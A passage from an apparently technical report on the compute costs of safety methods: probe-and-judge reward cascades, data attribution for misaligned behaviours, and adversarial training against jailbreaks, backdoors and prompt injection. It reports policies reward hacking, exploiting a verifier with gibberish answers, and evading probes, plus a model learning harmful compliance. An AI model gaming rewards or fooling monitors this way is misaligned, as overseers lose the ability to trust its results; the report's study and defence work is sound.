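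The flagged fraction can also be much higher in training. Anthropic's cost estimates count only harmless inputs, on the assumption that harmful ones are a negligible share of traffic. In the programming exercises with a loophole, the unprotected policy eventually hacked in 79 percent of its answers. A probe that caught 90 percent of those hacks would flag at least 71 percent of rollouts, so the cascade would save less than 30 percent of the judge's cost. The developer could at least notice the rising flag rate and stop the run.

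A simple check may flag many attempts even when misbehaviour is rare. *FrogNano* (2026), an account of training a small coding agent, used simple rules to search 2,499 recorded attempts for signs of reward hacking. The rules flagged 546, or 22 percent, and a language model that read those confirmed only 31. The rules still reduced the language model's reading by 78 percent, but this two-stage screening was for analysis and supplied no reward.

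Difficult tasks raise the fraction further. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a fast judge that calls GPT-6 when it is unsure which of two answers is better. On two sets of hard questions, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy but sent 68 and 89 percent of the pairs to GPT-6, and it cost 75.5 percent as much as GPT-6 alone. The median wait fell only from 1.91 seconds to 1.87. A synchronous training step has to wait for its slowest score, so a cascade may save a lot of compute without shortening the step. With 1,024 rollouts per step and a flag rate of 5 percent, for example, each step still sends about 51 rollouts to the judge.

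The most serious difference is that the policy learns from the hacks the cascade misses. Suppose a probe catches 75 percent of hacks and a judge recognizes 95 percent of the ones it receives, so that together they catch 71 percent. In the environment that Wong and colleagues used, a missed hack gets a reward of 3.5 and a caught one gets 0.5. Hacking would then average 1.36, compared with 1.25 for an honest attempt. Sending every rollout to the judge would reduce the average for hacking to 0.65. With the probe in place, even a perfect judge would only reduce it to 1.25, the same as for an honest attempt, because the probe would still miss 25 percent of hacks.

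The red-teaming results may therefore be a poor guide to how a cascade would hold up as a reward. A run with 1,024 rollouts per step produces more than 198,000 of them within 200 steps. Most aren't attempts to fool anything, but each update makes rollouts that happen to fool the cascade more likely. In the high-stakes study, humour sometimes lowered the probes' scores on dangerous prompts, a weakness that a policy could plausibly find this way. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) notes a similar problem with the fast judge that calls GPT-6, which became less reliable at choosing which pairs to send on when their style was misleading. In response, a developer can lower the probe's threshold, which raises *f*, or send the judge a few randomly chosen unflagged rollouts as well.

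In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) argue that intervening during training encourages models to hide their hacking. They instead simulate training runs in advance to choose those in which hacking is likely to take longest to appear.

### Cascades that have supplied a reward

A few experiments have trained policies with cascaded rewards. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combined an 8-billion-parameter reward model with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt, and the reward model compared them in pairs. It also estimated how much each pair differed from its training data, and the pairs that differed most went to DeepSeek-R1. The software converted the judge's verdict into a difference in reward, and each answer's advantage was its average margin over the other three. Because the method compares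 pairs, the two models don't need to score individual answers on the same scale. But the judge's verdicts can't convey a small preference, because a tie counts as a margin of zero and any other verdict counts as a large margin.

Without the judge, the trained policy won 28.1 percent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers. Sending the most unfamiliar 18.3 percent of pairs to the judge raised this to 29.8 percent, while sending a similar number of randomly chosen pairs gave 28.5 percent. The differences are small and have no error margins, and Xu and colleagues didn't compare these policies with one trained with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair.

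Their tests on fixed data show a larger benefit. On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, sending 44 percent of pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 68 to 82 percent, compared with 88 percent when the judge handled every pair. Those pairs took 3,007 seconds to process, while the same number chosen at random took 2,615. The pairs that confuse a reward model also seem to take a judge longer, so the formula underestimates the compute needed if $c_2$ is the compute for an average case.

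Mathematics cascades often begin with a program that compares the policy's answer with the correct one. Such programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones because of differences in format or wording. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, found that 38.5 percent of the answers one program rejected on a large dataset were correct. During training, the program wrongly rejected about 20 percent of all rollouts. Their 1.5-billion-parameter verifier rechecks only the rejected answers and outputs only "True" or "False". It added 6 percent to training compute and raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's average score on four benchmarks from 51.8 to 54.5 percent.

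Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used a verifier and a policy of the same sizes, but their verifier wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Training took 25.7 percent longer, and the average score rose from 55.0 to 57.3 percent. The written reasoning probably explains much of the difference in compute.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned their verifier to make it more accurate, and the policy learned to exploit it. After about 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply while the policy's real accuracy fell. The policy was answering with a single opening brace or a long string of gibberish, which the program correctly rejected but the verifier accepted. In this design an answer earns the reward if either check accepts it, so the policy only has to exploit one of them. Similarly, in a cascade that penalizes misbehaviour, a hack escapes the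 penalty if either check misses it.

A verifier that outputs a verdict without reasoning was more reliable. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with one, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score for the same answers.

All three experiments rewarded helpfulness or correct answers. For judging whether an AI system is behaving safely, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that a judge that uses little compute should ask for further guidance when it is unsure. This requires detecting when the judge might be wrong, and language models are unreliable at reporting their own uncertainty. The paper suggests training the judge to state its uncertainty, checking whether its answers stay consistent when the input changes slightly, or using a probe on its activations.

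## What does it cost to trace a behaviour to its training data?

When a judge, probe or cascade finds a problem in a model's behaviour, a developer may want to know which training examples caused it, so they can remove or correct them. Researchers call identifying these examples data attribution.

The most direct method is to remove an example, train the model again and see whether the behaviour changes. With 3.8 million examples, that would take 3.8 million training runs. An *influence function* estimates the result from a single trained model:

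$$\mathcal{I}(z,q) = g_q^{\top}\,(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\,g_z$$

Here $g_z$ is the gradient for training example *z*. It has one number per weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the model's loss (its prediction error) on *z*. $g_q$ is the gradient for the *query*, the output the developer wants to explain. The score is high when the two gradients point in similar directions, which means that an update that helps the model predict *z* also makes the query output more likely.

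The matrix *H* measures the curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Its inverse amplifies directions in which the loss is nearly flat, because a single example can move the weights further there before the other examples offset the change. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse from becoming enormous where the curvature is close to zero.

The formula needs a separate gradient for every training example. A forward and a backward pass take 6*N* FLOPs per token, so computing all the gradients takes about as much compute as training on the whole dataset once. Ordinary training computes them too, but adds them together across each batch and keeps only the total.

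Storing the gradients is even harder. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one gradient in 16-bit numbers takes 140 GB, so 3.8 million of them would need about 530 petabytes. A developer who doesn't store them has to recompute them all for each new batch of queries. If each gradient could be compressed to 100,000 numbers, the whole set would need only about 760 GB, which fits on one large drive.

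The curvature matrix is even larger, with one entry for every pair of weights. That is about 5 × 10²¹ entries for this model, so nobody computes it exactly.

### Simplifying the curvature

The usual approximation is EK-FAC, which *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) describes in two stages. The first stage, K-FAC, ignores interactions between layers. Within each layer, it replaces the curvature matrix with two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has 67 million weights, so its exact curvature matrix would have 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries, while the two smaller matrices have 134 million in total.

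K-FAC's two matrices define a set of directions and an estimate of the curvature along each. EK-FAC keeps the directions but replaces each estimate with the model's average squared gradient along that direction.

EK-FAC makes the curvature practical to compute, but it still needs the training gradients. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested EK-FAC on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, with about 233,000 training sequences. Preparation took 7 hours. Each batch of 487 queries then took 20 hours because the software recomputed every training gradient.

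### Storing less of each gradient

LoGra, an earlier method, computes the training gradients once and stores a compressed version of each. The gradient for a layer is a grid of numbers with one row per output and one column per input. LoGra shrinks both dimensions with random matrices, which roughly preserve how similar two gradients are. It shrinks the inputs and the output gradients before combining them, so it never has to compute the full grid.

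On Apertus-70B, an openly released model, Li and colleagues used LoGra to shrink an 8,192 by 8,192 grid of gradient values to 16 by 16, or 256 numbers. Their own method, LoRIF, can shrink the same grid less, to 128 by 128. It then approximates the result as the product of two lists of 128 numbers, so it also stores 256 numbers. On Apertus, the two lists preserved 55 to 74 percent of the gradient's energy, the sum of its squared entries. The approximation is rough, but the benefit of the larger grid outweighs the loss.

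Larger grids also need larger curvature matrices. With about 150,000 numbers per layer, a single layer's matrix would take up more than 80 GB. LoRIF keeps only the strongest few hundred or few thousand directions and treats the rest as flat.

The table shows results for 3.8 million fine-tuning examples on two H200 GPUs. To compute the score, Li and colleagues trained the model for one more step on the examples ranked highest for a query, then measured how much more likely the query's answer became. A GiB is about 7 percent larger than a GB.

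| Method | Preparation | Storage | Time for 1,000 queries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 180 hours | 1,815 GiB | 18 minutes | 0.18 |
| LoRIF, smaller grid | 186 hours | 334 GiB | 4 minutes | 0.26 |
| LoRIF, larger grid | 200 hours | 1,335 GiB | 14 minutes | 0.39 |

Compression barely affects preparation time, because nearly all of that time goes to computing the gradients. Li and colleagues cut every example to 512 tokens, and preparation still took 360 to 400 GPU-hours, or roughly $1,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. A developer only has to do this once, and another thousand queries then take minutes.

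LoRIF's larger grid takes 20 hours longer to prepare than LoGra and saves about four minutes per thousand queries. Recovering the extra time would take 295,000 queries, so the reason to choose it over LoGra is accuracy.

Li and colleagues could run a stricter test on GPT-2 small. They trained 500 models on random halves of the data and used rank correlation, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well each method's scores predicted the results.

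| Method | Storage | Time for 487 queries | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | 0.39 |
| LoRIF | 511 GiB | 287 s | 0.34 |
| LoGra | 575 GiB | 211 s | 0.31 |
| LoRIF | 16.6 GiB | 26 s | 0.21 |
| LoRIF | 4.1 GiB | 3 s | 0.14 |

Reducing storage from 511 to 4.1 GiB made LoRIF almost a hundred times faster but lost more than half of the correlation.

Heo and colleagues compress gradients further by storing a single bit for each number. They keep the directions in which EK-FAC finds the most curvature, then select the combinations of these that best describe the training gradients. For each combination, they record only whether the gradient is positive or negative. They also store one number per weight matrix for the typical size of these values. They keep the query's gradient at full precision.

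For a model with 32 billion parameters, this compression reduces each gradient from 62.4 GB to 115.6 KB, a factor of about 540,000. Computing and storing each compressed gradient takes about a quarter of a second on a B200 GPU, so 3.8 million would take about 260 hours. The method also needs about 1 GB of shared data for each weight matrix. The published sizes imply 448 such matrices, or nearly 500 GB of shared data, which is more than the 3.8 million compressed gradients would need. One-bit storage therefore saves the most when the dataset is very large.

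On GPT-2, the one-bit method, storing 96 KB per example, predicted the results of retraining better than LoGra, LoRIF and another compression method did with 16 times as much storage. Retraining the larger models would have taken too much compute, so Heo and colleagues checked how closely each method reproduced EK-FAC's rankings, a test that can't detect EK-FAC's own mistakes.

### Where compression loses accuracy

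*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that runs several attribution methods efficiently. Part of its speed comes from choosing how to represent each gradient. A layer's gradient for one example is the product of the layer's inputs and its output gradients, so the library can store those two factors instead of the full gradient matrix without losing information. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, the factors take less space if the example is shorter than 4,096 tokens. For a 10,000-token rollout, the full matrix would take less space.

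Liu and colleagues tested the accuracy of attribution scores by training three models on 512 short sequences, then replaying the training 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. The table shows how well the scores correlated with the measured effects of leaving sequences out. It also shows the time taken to process 64 queries on one B200 GPU.

| Method | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo 3, 7 billion |
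|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.66 in 17 s | 0.43 in 447 s | 0.40 in 3,444 s |
| EK-FAC, shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.70 in 15 s | 0.42 in 50 s | 0.30 in 126 s |
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.85 in 1,137 s | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, sampled entries | 0.76 in 28 s | 0.64 in 103 s | 0.63 in 170 s |

Shrinking the gradients to a 64 by 64 grid made little difference to EK-FAC's accuracy on the two smaller models. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it made attribution 27 times faster but reduced the correlation by a quarter, possibly because the grid preserves a smaller share of a larger layer.

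AdamW-influence was more accurate than EK-FAC on all three models, even when it used only a random sample of each gradient's entries. EK-FAC estimates influence from the finished model alone, while AdamW-influence tracks an example's update through the remaining training steps. AdamW-influence needs information about the optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates) from each step, so a developer has to plan for it before training begins. The test covered only 16 updates, and tracking an example through thousands would be harder.

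### Replacing gradients with activations

All these methods start from a particular output, the query. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Influence* that developers often want to explain a general trait, such as flattery, and that a single query can lead to training examples that merely share its wording. They instead use a direction *v* in the model's activations that represents the trait, such as one found by a probe. The score then estimates how much a training example affects the model's activation along *v*.

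This doesn't save time by itself, but Kowal and colleagues show how to get from it to much faster methods:

1. They treat the curvature as the same in every direction, which removes *H*.
2. They ignore how the weights connect the activations of the query and the training example. This leaves $v \cdot \nabla_a L(z)$, which measures whether the example pushes the activations *a* along *v*.
3. They replace that gradient with the difference between the activations for the training answer and for the answer the model would have written itself. This method is called Projection Difference.
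4. They drop the model's own answer. This leaves $v \cdot a(z)$, the output of an ordinary linear probe on the training example, and they call it Vector Filter.

The last two steps lose information. Vector Filter doesn't compare an example with the model's own answer, so it gives a high score to an example that shows the trait even if the model already behaves that way and has little to learn from it.

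| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s |
| Projection Difference | 142 s |
| Vector Filter | 57 s |

At these rates, a million examples would take about 13 days with an influence function and 16 hours with Vector Filter. The first two times exclude the time needed to prepare the curvature. A forward pass alone needs a third of the FLOPs of a forward and backward pass together, so most of the twentyfold gap probably comes from processing the gradients after computing them.

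Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as poor medical advice, starts to behave badly in general. Half of each training set was bad data, and they removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model. Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The faster methods did well when the bad data resembled the behaviour being tested, as with medical advice and extreme opinions. But Vector Filter sometimes failed to find harmful examples among mathematics problems with mistakes in them.

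Vector Filter, the fastest method, did best on real conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on all the conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its score for malicious behaviour from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 percent that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with a malice score of 0.8. This is weaker evidence than the tests with deliberately bad data, because even training on all the conversations did little harm.

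### A harmful behaviour in preference data

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) used activations to explain a problem that nobody had planted in OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released its training data and intermediate checkpoints. One stage of training taught the model to prefer the accepted answer to the rejected one in each of 378,000 pairs. Before this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but complied 95 percent of the time when the prompt included "no more than 50 words".

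To find the cause, Goodfire collected 150 harmful prompts on which the model had changed in this way. For each prompt, it subtracted the average activations for the old answer from those for the new one, then averaged the differences into a single direction. For every training pair, it likewise subtracted the rejected answer's average activations from the accepted answer's, and it ranked the pairs by how closely the result matched that direction. The highest-ranked pairs were mostly harmful requests in which the accepted answer complied and the rejected answer refused.

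Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63 percent. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs reduced it by 78 percent but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. Twenty other models had written the dataset's answers, and removing every pair that involved the four worst of them reduced the behaviour by 84 percent.

Goodfire compared the probe with an AI judge (GPT-5-mini) and a gradient-based method. The probe's ranking worked best when Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two did better when Goodfire removed only a few thousand. Ranking the dataset cost about $30 in GPU time with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge.

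These figures exclude the work of building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, Goodfire started with 8,000. For each prompt, it generated 100 answers from each checkpoint with the added instruction and another 100 without it. GPT-5-mini then scored all 3.2 million answers, over four times as many as the judge scored to rank the dataset. At the same price per answer, this would have cost about $2,100, though the real cost may have been lower because many of the answers were short refusals.

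The gradient-based method used the same 150 prompts, so the probe still had the advantage over it. The judge needed only a short instruction, so it was probably cheaper overall for a single behaviour and a dataset of this size, although its ranking was less effective. By the break-even formula, the probe would start to save money after about five passes over the dataset. A developer could break even sooner by generating fewer than 100 answers per prompt.

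### When filtering does no better than chance

A 2026 experiment on OLMo 3, a newer model in the same series, had a much less encouraging result. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version on about 25,000 examples, a 1 percent sample of its original fine-tuning data. They chose several behaviours that this training made more common, such as telling people that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of an issue and refusing requests.

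Researchers ranked the training examples for each behaviour using four methods: EK-FAC, a probe, a comparison of activations before and after fine-tuning, and an AI judge. They then removed the top 10 or 25 percent, retrained the model, and compared the results with those from removing the same number of examples at random. For most behaviours, with refusal the main exception, no method did clearly better than random removal, regardless of how much compute it used.

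The methods themselves worked. In a separate test, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, then had each method choose 6,000 of the 12,000 to remove.

| Examples removed | Risky examples among them | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Chosen by EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Chosen by activation changes | 4,058 | 6.1% |
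| Chosen by probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Chosen by AI judge | 5,837 | 0% |

Here the judge was nearly perfect, and EK-FAC was only slightly better than chance. EK-FAC took about two hours on eight H200s, mostly on curvature calculations that can be reused for other behaviours. The judge had to reread the whole dataset for each behaviour, so it used the most compute when the researchers traced five behaviours. Retraining the model to check a ranking took more compute still, so a developer may use more compute checking a ranking than producing it.

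### Why the results differ

The financial advice was a distinct group of examples that taught something the rest of the data didn't. OLMo 2's harmful behaviour also had an identifiable source, in pairs that rewarded compliance. Many of the OLMo 3 behaviours may have had no such source, because the model had already been trained on a large amount of assistant-like text earlier. Fine-tuning on almost anything may then have been enough to make it act like an assistant, with all the habits of that role.

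Several results support this explanation. Training only on coding problems, or only on reasoning problems, produced most of the same behaviours. The researchers also cut off the fine-tuned model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and had the earlier model continue them. For most behaviours, it continued in the same way. When they started from a checkpoint that hadn't yet seen the assistant-like text, training on a narrow subject reproduced the behaviours less well.

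Filtering didn't stop the model from validating people's feelings, even though the test with unfinished answers suggested that fine-tuning had taught this behaviour. The examples that taught it may have been spread too widely across the data for removing a quarter of the data to make a difference.

Filtering clearly affected only one behaviour in OLMo 3, refusal, and the OLMo 2 problem was a failure to refuse, so the two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Preference pairs are also easier to attribute than single answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share, such as the topic, and leaves what the training rewarded.

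The results also depend on what a developer does with the examples after finding them. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to find the 2.5 percent of fine-tuning examples that most influenced whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the prompts but replacing the answers with ones that declined made the models decline much more often, and had a larger effect than rewriting randomly chosen examples.

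The pattern was similar for refusing harmful requests. On one set of jailbreak prompts, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.79 after ordinary training. Deleting influential examples gave a score of 0.78, while rewriting them as refusals raised it to 0.88. Rewriting random examples gave 0.80. However, rewriting the influential examples also made the model do worse on a test of needless refusals, where its score fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

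Influence scores were more useful for rewriting examples than for deleting them, which is odd because an influence function predicts the effect of giving an example slightly more or less weight. Luo and colleagues suggest that the scores identify examples closely related to the behaviour, and that changing the answer makes better use of that connection than deletion does. Deleting one of thousands of examples that teach the same thing leaves the others in place, while rewriting it also trains the model against what they teach. This fits Goodfire's finding that swapping labels worked better than removing the pairs.

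### Attribution during training

Attribution after training requires another pass over the data and, if it finds a problem, another training run. A developer could avoid both by scoring each example as the model learns from it. Training already computes the layer inputs and output gradients that attribution needs, and software can copy them before the training program sums the gradients across examples.

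Liu and colleagues tried this while fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model on general instructions to improve its summaries of conversations. At each step, the software compared the gradient for one held-out summary with the gradient for each of the eight training examples in the batch. It then filtered out the four that matched least well before updating the weights, so attribution served as a training signal.

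The method lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 6.31 to 5.11 on summaries. It also raised the time per step by 64 percent, from 89 to 146 milliseconds. One extra example in a batch of eight should add only about an eighth to the compute if it is as long as the others, so most of the added time probably went into comparing gradients and removing the rejected examples.

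*In-run Data Shapley* is another way to do attribution in a single run. A Shapley value is an example's average contribution across many possible training sets, so calculating it would normally require training many models. Liu and colleagues describe the in-run version as assigning contributions within the one run that took place.

Attribution during training has one advantage in reinforcement learning. The policy generates new rollouts at every step, so an index of stored gradients would soon describe data the policy no longer produces. Liu and colleagues provide code to capture gradients from a GRPO trainer, but they tested data selection only in supervised fine-tuning.

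The FLOP rule gives a rough estimate of the compute that tracing would take in reinforcement learning. If a step has 1,024 rollouts and takes 8*N* FLOPs per token, computing the gradient for one target as long as a rollout would add less than 0.1 percent. Comparing that gradient exactly with every rollout's gradient takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, or 2*N* FLOPs per token. This adds 25 percent, the same as having a second model as large as the policy read every rollout. Shrinking the gradients first, as LoGra does, would greatly reduce the compute for this comparison but lose some accuracy.

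The developer would still need to choose a target. With a recorded example of reward hacking, they could find the rollouts that push the policy towards that hack, but they might miss a hack that nobody has seen yet. Comparing gradients at a single step measures only the immediate effect of an update. In the OLMo 3 experiment, even training on unrelated coding problems brought out most of the behaviours, so a filter that removes individual examples would have had little to remove.

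## What does it cost to attack a model while training it?

Filtering training data can only remove causes of failures that someone has already noticed. Developers can also look for new failures by attacking the model while they train it, then training it to resist the attacks that worked. Researchers call this adversarial training, and it puts one loop inside another:

1. The software takes a training example, such as a harmful request that the model should refuse.
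2. In the inner loop, it searches for a change to the request, or to the activations inside the model, that makes the model comply. It improves the change one step at a time.
3. In the outer loop, it updates the weights so that the model refuses despite the change.
4. It moves to another example and searches again, because an attack on the old weights may not work on the new ones.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write both loops as one expression:

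$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in T(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is the request, *y* is the right answer, $\delta$ is the change, and *T*(*x*) is the set of changes the search may make. The loss *L* is high when the model *f*, with weights $\theta$, is unlikely to give the right answer. The search chooses $\delta$ to raise the loss, and the update adjusts $\theta$ to lower it.

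The inner loop uses most of the compute. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, count it with the usual FLOP rule, except that the search doesn't change the weights and so skips the half of the backward pass that computes their gradients. Over *T* tokens, each search step takes 2*NT* for the forward pass and at most 2*NT* for the backward pass. If the search changes activations a quarter of the way through the model, the backward pass can also stop there, after three quarters of the layers. With *k* search steps and a backward pass through a fraction $\rho$ of the model, the search takes

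$$k\,(2+2\rho)\,NT$$

With 16 steps and $\rho$ = 0.75, the search takes 56*NT*. Updating the model on one clean and one adversarial example takes 12*NT*, so the search uses nearly five times as much compute as the update. Together they use about eleven times as much as ordinary fine-tuning on one example.

Running the same search on every rollout would add 700 percent to the compute of an 8*N* reinforcement learning step, compared with 25 percent for an equal-sized judge that reads each rollout once. The search would increase the step's time by a smaller percentage, because each pass processes all the tokens at once. At the speeds implied by the DeepSpeed-Chat timings, 56*NT* of search would take about as long as generating the rollout. If a developer attacked only one rollout in a hundred, the search would add about 7 percent to the compute.

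### From words to activations

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of how well models refuse harmful requests, introduced R2D2, the first method of attacking a model during training that worked well on language models. R2D2 searched for words to use in the attack. Words can't change by small amounts, so it had to test many substitutions to make each improvement. Finding one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on an A100 GPU.

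To reduce the compute spent on attacks during training, R2D2 kept a pool of 180 attacks. At each of 500 updates, it took eight attacks from the pool, improved them for five steps against the model's current weights, and trained the model on them. Every 50 updates, it restarted a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Finding eight attacks from scratch for every update would have taken about 1,330 GPU-hours.

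After R2D2 training, the same kind of attack succeeded 5.9 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent against Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model with conventional safety training. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike the one used in training, such as those in which another language model rewrites the request.

Xhonneux and colleagues instead changed the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. These numbers can change by small amounts, and one backward pass computes how to adjust all of them together, so ten search steps were enough. The altered embeddings usually don't match any real words, so it wasn't obvious that training on them would protect a model from attacks written in words.

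In tests, attacks in which another model rewrites the request succeeded 10 percent of the time against a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, and 40 percent of the time against the R2D2 model. R2D2 also refused harmless commands, such as "Tell me a story". The comparison used only 40 harmful requests, and none of the models had more than 7 billion parameters.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed activations in several hidden layers as well as the embeddings. On Llama 3 8B, this reduced the success rate of rewritten requests to 3.3 percent, from 14.3 percent after ordinary refusal training. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.9 to 61.3 percent.

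Changing activations can also expose failures that a search over words might never find. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. A search over words would have to find the trigger, but a change to the activations can produce the behaviour without it. Sheshadri and colleagues used this method to weaken backdoors without using the triggers in training.

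### Why the reported savings differ

The two papers report very different savings over R2D2, partly because they measure different things.

| What the comparison measures | Saving over R2D2 |
|---|---|
| Passes needed to find one attack, embeddings | 128.5 times |
| Passes in a whole training run, embeddings | 299 times |
| Time for one weight update, embeddings | about 490 times |
| Passes in a whole training run, embeddings and hidden layers | over 700 times |
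| GPU-hours for a whole run, embeddings and hidden layers | about 36 times |

The figure of 299 reflects shorter training and smaller batches as well as a faster search. It applies to the version of the method that trains on pairs of good and bad answers. Based on the published totals, the other version reduces compute by a factor of about 700.

GPU-hours are the closest of these measures to what a developer pays. Counting passes exaggerates the difference because a GPU can test many word substitutions in one batch, while the steps of an embedding search must run one after another. A 36-fold saving is still large, though the original R2D2 run would have cost only about $256 at $2 per GPU-hour. The cost matters much more for a larger model or a longer run.

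Taking fewer search steps can save more compute. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a single large step instead of ten, and the model became about as robust but lost slightly more general ability. By the FLOP formula, a single step reduces the compute for an embedding search from 40*NT* to 4*NT*, which is less than the update itself requires.

### Searching on a smaller model

He and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the compute needed for latent training. First, they froze the model and trained only a correction to the activations at one layer. The correction works in 64 directions, so it has at most 0.02 percent as many parameters as the model. The backward pass for the update can stop at that layer.

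Second, they ran the search on a *surrogate*, a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed, and then applied the resulting change to the full model. The feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the model's parameters. To choose which neurons to keep, they multiplied each neuron's activation by its gradient, which estimates how much the neuron affects the loss.

The tests used models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each cell gives the compute per 512-token example in trillions of FLOPs, followed by the success rate of a word-level attack after training.

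| Method | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 3 billion | Pythia, 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| R2D2 | 3,750; 58% | 331; 35% | 162; 19% |
| Embedding changes | 185; 8% | 76; 35% | 32; 19% |
| Latent changes | 167; 2% | 66; 10% | 29; 14% |
| Small correction and surrogate | 140; 15% | 39; 26% | 20; 33% |

The new method used 29.6 percent less compute than latent training on average, but two to eight times as many attacks succeeded. On Qwen, a simpler attack that tries random tokens succeeded 38 percent of the time after training with the new method, compared with 6 percent after latent training.

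The figure for Llama may understate the saving, because it matches the paper's formula only if the search runs on the full model. With a quarter of the neurons removed, the formula gives about 118 trillion FLOPs instead of 140 trillion.

The surrogate can't be much smaller than the full model. On Pythia, removing a quarter of the neurons cut the total compute by about 20 percent and raised the attack's success from 26 to 33 percent. Removing half raised it to 89 percent, because changes found on the surrogate no longer worked on the full model. Removing a quarter at random raised it to 95 percent.

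Halving the number of search steps is simpler than building a surrogate. By the same formula, latent training on Llama with four steps instead of eight would save about 34 percent of the compute. Xhonneux and colleagues lost little robustness with a single step, so a developer should probably try reducing the steps first.

The new method's clearest advantage is that it uses less memory. On Qwen, it reduced the time per step by only 13 percent but peak memory by 74 percent, from 56 to 15 gigabytes. A developer could therefore run it on a GPU with much less memory.

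Latent training gave little protection in another of He and colleagues' tests, where the attack added ten tokens to inputs of only 12 to 20. The attack succeeded 92 percent of the time against an undefended model, 88 percent after latent training, and 4 percent after R2D2. Small changes to activations may not prepare a model for an attack that adds almost as much text as the original prompt. All these tests used 100 examples per attack and were run on classifiers, so the results may differ for models that write answers.

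### Attacking between training rounds

Developers can also search less often. Mazeika and colleagues mention an earlier method that generated new attacks only four times during training. In their R2D2 runs, He and colleagues used four to seven rounds, each time searching for attacks on 200 examples and then updating the weights 200 times. The search still accounted for over 97 percent of the compute.

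In GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a prompt when all the rollouts for that prompt earn the same reward, so old attacks stop being useful for training once the model has learned to resist them. A fixed set of attacks also encourages overfitting. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) observe in *GPT-Red*, an account of OpenAI's automated attacker, that models can learn the specific patterns in a limited set of attacks while remaining vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

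People can supply more varied attacks, but too slowly to do so at every training step. Developers can collect their attacks between training rounds and use an automated search to produce variations.

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a continuous version of this. Atlas is a browser with an agent that can read web pages and act for the user. A *prompt injection* is an instruction hidden in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to find injections that work. According to the company's statement in ITPro, it continuously trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker and prioritizes attacks that currently succeed, which avoids training on attacks the agent already resists.

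Google DeepMind also uses automated attacks to fine-tune Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers this training and a separate evaluation with attacks that adapt to the defence.

### Paying once for an attacker

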